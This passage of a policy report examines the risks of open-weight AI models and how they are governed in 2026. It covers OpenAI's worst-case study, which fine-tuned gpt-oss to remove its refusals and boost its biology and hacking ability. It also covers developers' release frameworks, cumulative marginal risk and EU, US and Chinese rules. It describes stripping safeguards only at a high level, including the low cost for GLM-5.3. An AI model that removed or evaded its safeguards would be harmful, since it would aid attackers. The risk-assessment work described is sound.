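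Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, played the part of the attacker. They imagined a skilled team with millions of dollars to spend on computing, able to train an existing model further but not to build one like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools in three ways:

- To remove refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities.
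- To increase its biological ability, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions. They also had OpenAI's o3 plant errors in laboratory protocols for the model to find.
- To increase its hacking ability, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

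The biology training helped a lot, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It answered written questions well but was worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. On four more tests, run with help from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the model did about as well as o3 on average. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

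After the hacking training, the model's score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Repeated attempts would help an attacker, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That many tries might be practical for someone searching published code in private, but would probably expose an intruder on a live network.

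OpenAI had already rated o3 below High in both areas, so it concluded that the altered gpt-oss was below High too, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed. On most biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing the gpt-oss weights might slightly increase biological risk, and OpenAI published them.

The study's great strength is that it tested the model an attacker could make, not just the one OpenAI released. Its conclusions are less certain than the procedure suggests, for reasons Wallace and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They didn't fine-tune the Chinese models the same way, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But they also gave gpt-oss fairly simple tools and didn't restore the dangerous biology text OpenAI had filtered out, so a determined attacker might get more from it. Most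 of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The safety margin was also thin, because OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

The hacking result is less reassuring now. Most of the model's failures in OpenAI's test came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing its time poorly and giving up too soon. Later open models are much better agents, and K3.1 Pro has completed attacks on simulated networks with ordinary protection. One of the best open models of late 2026 could plausibly reach High in cybersecurity if OpenAI repeated the test on it.

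### The limits other developers apply

Meta has also published a safety framework, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it restricts anything. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, it published no assessment of them against the framework. Özcan and colleagues point out that the framework doesn't commit Meta to disclosing the results. Mistral had published only a scheme for screening users' inputs. One company could therefore release the weights of a model that another considered too dangerous to release.

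Z.ai has gone further than most open-weight developers. In November 2026, it and the social enterprise Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which sorts models into three zones:

- Green: the developer may publish the weights, because even maliciously altered versions would pose an acceptable risk.
- Yellow: the developer releases the model in stages or only to approved users.
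- Red: the developer suspends the release.

The zone depends on four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after experts modify it, and how well society can withstand the harm. Z.ai and Concordia recommend a lower capability limit for open weights than for closed models. They reason that a single release reaches every kind of attacker at once, including those who rely on others to remove the safeguards.

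These principles are sensible but leave a lot to the developer's judgement. The four factors have no scores or weights, and Z.ai and Concordia recommend considering the factors together. They also tie the amount of testing to how a model compares with the closed frontier, so a model well below it could get lighter checks despite being far more dangerous than anything available two years earlier.

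Z.ai and Concordia present the release of GLM-5.3 as good practice. Z.ai first let selected security partners test the model, then widened access and opened the API, and finally published the weights. This gave defenders some warning, but the restrictions ended once the weights were out, and GLM-5.3 could still carry out the Firefox attacks. Staged release therefore only delays unrestricted access unless the developer is prepared to stop before publishing the weights.

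Moonshot's policy for K3.1 Pro is close to a rule that only delays release, since Moonshot compares the model with closed models that have been public for at least three months. If Anthropic or OpenAI releases a model that can break into a hospital's computer systems, the policy allows the release of weights for an equally capable model three months later.

### When each release looks harmless beside the last

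Marginal risk has the same weakness when developers keep updating the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises without anyone noticing.

How much a new open model appears to help attackers depends on which earlier model it is compared with. K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's exploit test, which is 48 points more than Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous open model, but 5 points less than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open model that was already public. Moonshot can truthfully argue that its release added little to what attackers could download, and DeepSeek can later use K3.1 Pro to make the same argument about its next model.

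Limiting how much risk each release adds doesn't limit the total. Suppose every developer accepts a release that raises attackers' success rate by no more than 5 percentage points over the best existing open model. Ten such releases in a row could take the rate from 30% to 80% without anyone breaking the rule. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues advised developers in 2025 to consider absolute risk as well.

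One remedy is to compare every new model with what attackers could do on a fixed date, such as January 1, 2026, so that successive increases add up. Another is to set a limit that applies regardless of what rivals have released. Both are awkward for a developer that reaches the limit second, which would have to withhold a model much like one that anybody can already download.

### Is withholding futile?

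Tom Uren, who writes a security newsletter, calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle", because open models keep improving and routine hacking no longer needs a frontier model. He wants governments to put less effort into restricting closed models and more into securing government and company systems. He also thinks they should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

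Better security is worthwhile whether or not developers release weights, but it takes time, which is the main argument for delaying release. *Import AI 465* quotes UK AISI's conclusion that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before open models catch up. Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter, co-founded Anthropic, which benefits if people see closed models as safer, but UK AISI has no such interest. The desktop computer Uren describes is also some way off, since the strongest open models still need data-centre hardware.

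Whether withholding weights helps depends on whom it delays. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) points out that a state or a rich criminal group may be able to steal a closed model, distil it or buy access through an intermediary, while a small organisation defending itself often can't. In Commey's illustrative figures, well-resourced attackers have a 61% chance of finding a substitute for a withheld model within a year, compared with 50% for ordinary defenders, so withholding delays the defenders more. But casual attackers have few substitutes, so they gain the most from a public release.

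A common compromise is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. This creates a real head start only if they put protections in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. Commey gives the chance of that as:

chance = d / (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × w))

Here d is the yearly rate at which defenders finish their protections, a is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and w is the length of the head start in years. An average wait of three months means a rate of 4. The table below applies the formula to invented but plausible waiting times.

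| Head start | Attackers' average wait for a substitute | Chance if defenders need 3 months on average | Chance if they need a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5 months | 58% | 22% |
| 10 months | 5 months | 62% | 28% |
| 10 months | 10 months | 76% | 38% |

If one developer doubles its delay while rivals keep publishing, the chance rises by only 4 to 6 points, because attackers use a rival's model instead. If the rivals wait too, it rises by 16 to 18 points. On these figures, Uren is largely right about a developer acting alone, but a delay by all the leading developers would be considerably more useful. Even then, defenders who need a year to respond would usually be too late.

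Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a head start followed by publication in 31%, permanent control in 18% and publishing with few safeguards in 7%. These shares aren't probabilities, and they change a lot with the range of assumptions. When Commey widened the range, the share for permanent control rose from 18% to 32%. No policy was best under every combination, so two equally capable models may call for different decisions if attackers can easily find a substitute for only one of them.

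The argument that withholding weights is futile is strongest when a rival has already published an equivalent model. Withholding another then does little to stop attackers and may deprive defenders of a better tool. The argument is much weaker when rivals are only expected to catch up. It also applies less well to biology than to hacking, since nobody has shown that existing open models offer the same help in biology.

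### Positions in 2026

Dario Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, he argues that tests should determine whether open models pose extra risk and whether developers can reduce it. He would test for cyber, biological and alignment risks, and welcomes proposals to exempt weaker models, such as those from universities and start-ups. Clark reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a US standards body. Developers would submit models to it up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily.

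The companies that signed the July letter Microsoft published accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But they oppose "premature restrictions" and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If "demonstrated" means the harm has already happened, this is a poor basis for limiting releases, because the weights are public by then. If it includes harm demonstrated in tests, the signatories and Amodei are closer than their public quarrel suggests. OpenAI, one of the signatories, told the US Senate in 2023 that it supported licensing or registration for the most capable models, as Commey notes.

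Some people would put more effort into supplying good open models than into restricting them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalising open models would hand leadership to other countries. Elizabeth Seger, the lead author of the 2023 paper, now works at the Tony Blair Institute. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), she told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent power from being concentrated. She may not have changed her mind, since the 2023 paper also counted wider control among the benefits.

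In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the debate is about the wrong models, because the greatest danger is AI that improves itself and the closed laboratories are much closer to building it. danielms, who works for a company that hosts open models, wants to stop frontier development and sees no need to ban open weights. A halt would also limit what open developers could copy, though it wouldn't affect the models they have already published.

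None of these positions includes a specific test result at which a developer should withhold a model. Governments also lack a clear procedure for deciding when to restrict weights, though they recognise that doing so is one of the strongest safeguards available, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part. China's leaders want both openness and control, and Webster (2026) finds in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that they have not yet decided how to balance the two.

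## What do governments ask of open-weight developers?

The European Union, the United States and China ask developers for documents, risk assessments or early access, but none has a published rule requiring permission for every release of weights. The EU's rules are the most detailed. The US government relies on export law and a framework it has kept secret. China has drafted export controls that could give it a say over some releases before they happen. All three have far more power over developers on their own territory than over weights posted abroad.

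### What open models escape under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Every such developer has four duties:

1. Write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request.
2. Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do.
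3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training data.

Developers are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use. The July 2026 amendment to the Act left this exemption unchanged, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* explains that open-source developers outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. The other two duties still apply because published weights reveal little about the training data. Moonshot has not disclosed the data behind Kimi K3, which appears to conflict with the fourth duty.

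The Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly. A licence that makes large users negotiate a separate agreement doesn't qualify, so K3 doesn't get the exemption. DeepSeek's MIT-licensed models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

### When the exemption ends

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples of such risk, including making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and losing control of autonomous models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate of that number is:

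operations = 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. Yet V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and did better on most tests. K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so it would cross the threshold at 16 trillion training tokens. It is probably above the threshold, since Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens for the much smaller K2.

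The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* lists the criteria, which include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider.

The summary *EU AI Act* lists four more duties for developers of models with systemic risk: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping it secure. The first two make sense for an open-weight model and are most useful before release. The last two fit closed models better, because a developer can't report incidents it never sees, and protecting weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them.

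A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, which can be well before release, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, and require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, though a recall can't reach copies that users have already downloaded. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

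### Who answers for a modified model?

Under the Commission's interpretation, someone who modifies a model becomes the developer of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If they can't find out how much computation the original used, and it poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. Those who exceed the threshold are responsible only for their changes.

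This means a hospital or start-up that fine-tunes an open model does not have to document how somebody else trained it. A person who removes a model's safeguards also takes on none of these duties. Removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 cost about $1,200, enough to rent an H200 chip for 280 hours. In that time the chip can do roughly 10^21 operations, less than 1/3,000 of the limit. Using the altered model to commit a crime still breaks other laws, but under the AI Act only the original developer has to assess what such changes could do.

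The original developer may also try to avoid responsibility by excluding the EU in its licence. If the exclusion is clear, the Commission treats a company that builds the model into a product for the European market as the model's developer. That company then takes on duties it may be unable to carry out, because it doesn't know how the model was trained.

### American policy up to 2025

In its July 2024 report, the NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open weights for now. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them, possibly by restricting access to weights.

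The Trump administration was more enthusiastic about open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated them as a way to spread American technology and values, and left the decision to publish to developers. Advocates of open models welcomed the plan's call for more investment, though Just Security noted that the executive branch had limited resources and influence in this area.

Some states have gone further. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Open developers aren't exempt, because publishing weights counts as releasing a model. The law doesn't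 let California block a release. It would cover K3 only if the model had been trained on at least about 160 trillion tokens.

### Testing before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directed a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order describes this framework as voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. Just Security argued that the president would have needed authority from Congress to impose licensing, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to do so without it.

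The government soon used export controls to restrict a release as well. A June 12 Commerce Department order barred foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the models on July 1. The department could use export law this way because the law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary". It was apparently triggered by a report from Amazon that someone had bypassed the model's safeguards, and the government had no agreed threshold for what made a model too dangerous. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

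The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it "voluntary" in name only. That seems fair, since developers now know what may happen to their next model if they decline to cooperate. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether developers may share their models with foreign governments. A company planning to publish weights therefore can't tell from any public document whether it must first offer the government a chance to test the model.

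This uncertainty matters more for open-weight developers than for closed ones. Anthropic could withdraw its models and restore them 19 days later, but nobody can withdraw published weights, so testing can change the outcome only if it happens before release.

### Could Washington stop an American release?

Export controls might work until a developer publishes a model's weights, but American export rules generally don't cover software and technology that anyone can obtain freely. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after weights are public, but only at the right "chokepoints".

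The Commerce Department could tell Meta or Amazon, before publication, that the company needs a licence to make a particular set of weights available to foreigners. Posting them online without one would then break the law. The department hasn't publicly tried this with an open-weight model, and a developer could challenge it on at least two grounds.

One legal problem is that Congress never gave the department this power. The Supreme Court now expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic or political importance, and deciding who may publish AI models would probably qualify. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the court's rulings leave the federal government a "narrow path".

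The other is freedom of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export rules for encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning fits weights less well, because people can't learn a developer's ideas by reading 2.8 trillion numbers, but researchers also publish weights to share their work. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. These would probably include clear criteria, short deadlines and a quick appeal to a judge, none of which the current framework is known to have.

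A law from Congress would remove the first objection and could be written to meet the second. Until Congress passes one, the government's power depends largely on companies choosing not to contest it.

### Weights published in China

None of these powers stops Moonshot or DeepSeek from publishing weights in China. The American government can only influence what happens after publication, and most of its measures and proposals concern who uses the weights.

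So far, the United States has mainly restricted its own agencies' use of DeepSeek. Texas, New York and Virginia had barred it from state government devices by February 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). In an order dated July 24, 2026 and published in October, the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order, issued under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains, also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek, though agencies can ask for exceptions, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and an abuse of national security, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes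 U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

The order names only DeepSeek. Reuters found in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

For private companies, the Trump administration has considered requiring disclosure instead of imposing a ban. Firms that use Chinese models would have to say so on their websites, according to three people cited in Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The aim is to embarrass companies into switching without angering Beijing or adding many rules. The requirement would apply to Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb said that it runs its few Chinese models only through American hosts, and that this keeps its data separate. It wasn't clear whether the idea of mandatory disclosure had much support.

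Members of Congress want to go further. After a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China compared Chinese models to the Huawei equipment that Congress later had to pay $5 billion to remove from American networks. Their 12 recommendations call for a list of the AI components in each product and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The committees also want an American open-weight programme. A separate bill, described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

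The Huawei comparison is only partly convincing. A company can replace a model more easily than a radio on a mast, and a model on an American server doesn't send data to China by itself. But the committees are right that a model is harder to trace, since anyone can modify it, rename it and build it into another product.

These measures may protect American users from faults or hidden behaviour in Chinese models. They do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because a criminal using GLM-5.3 for hacking would ignore a rule to disclose it on a website and would not be seeking federal contracts.

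Sanctions have the same weakness. The Commerce Department has considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes as a way to block American access to their technology. But the list mainly restricts what others may supply to a company, not what they may download from it. Z.ai is already on the list and still publishes weights.

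The US government might be able to ban the use of Chinese models entirely. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software under its power over technology from foreign adversaries. A similar order could forbid American companies to host or sell Chinese models. That would affect businesses and casual users, and running the largest models privately would be expensive because of their size. However, the emergency-powers law behind these orders exempts "informational materials", and courts used that exemption in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok. The exemption might also cover model weights.

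### China's draft export controls

China has the most direct power over the developers that publish the strongest open weights. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. The public could comment until November 15, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the proposal, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

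China's draft export controls have two categories. The stricter one would bar companies from exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, or of agents that serve defence, important infrastructure or central government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The other covers restricted technologies, which companies could export with a licence.

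Three provisions matter most for open-weight developers:

- Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers is outside the controls.
- Open-source exports get simplified licensing.
- The controls cover deploying restricted models abroad but not access through an API, website or app.

The first provision protects K3 and other published models, but it may not protect new ones. A model's weights aren't public until the developer releases them, so the first release could still need a licence if the model contains restricted technology. The second provision suggests that the ministry expects to require licences for some open-source exports, even if it grants them quickly. The draft leaves officials to settle the details that would determine how strict the rules are.

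The Chinese draft exempts API access and controls the transfer of the technology itself, whereas the US Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to two hosted models in June. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to keep Chinese technology under Chinese control, because API customers never receive the weights. It would also give developers a reason to keep their best models closed, though the ministry says most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

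The ministry also cites misuse as a reason, mentioning AI that writes and changes malicious software by itself. GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro can already do some of this. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the proposal. It isn't clear whether Moonshot had to register the model.

In talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai that began in June, Chinese officials considered options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The draft published in October is closer to light registration. But the government doesn't need a final rule to stop a release, since few Chinese companies would publish a model after officials had told them not to.

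### Who could stop a dangerous release?

| | Who could act | When | By what power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | European Commission | It may know of the model before release, but its formal powers mainly apply once the model is on the market | Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall; fines | Can't recall copies, and fines are hard to collect from a company with no European business |
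| United States | Commerce Department | Before publication, if it knows what the model can do | Export controls, backed by informal pressure | Untested for open weights and open to legal challenge |
| China | Commerce ministry | Before first publication | Export licences, if the draft becomes final; informal instructions | Aims partly at protecting technology, and the criteria are vague |

A government's power over an open-weight release depends heavily on where the developer is based. Moonshot opened the API for K3.1 Pro twelve days before it published the weights. During that time, Chinese officials could have told Moonshot to stop the release. The European Commission could have asked questions and threatened a fine. American officials could have tested the model through the API, but they had no clear legal way to keep Moonshot from publishing the weights. For Amazon's Ergo, the American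 and Chinese positions would be reversed.

After a model is published, the power to restrict it shifts to whichever government has authority over the sites and data centres that hold the copies. Hugging Face is an American company, so a US order to take down a model might work there, but users could still get the same file from a Chinese site such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

A government that restricts only its own developers also risks driving customers to foreign models. Stratfor warned in June that the American limits could hand Chinese rivals a victory. A strict Chinese licence would carry the same risk for China if American companies kept publishing weights. The United States and China oversee nearly all the developers of the strongest open-weight models, so a limit that both enforced before publication would cover most of the danger. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced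 AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither requires them to stop a release.
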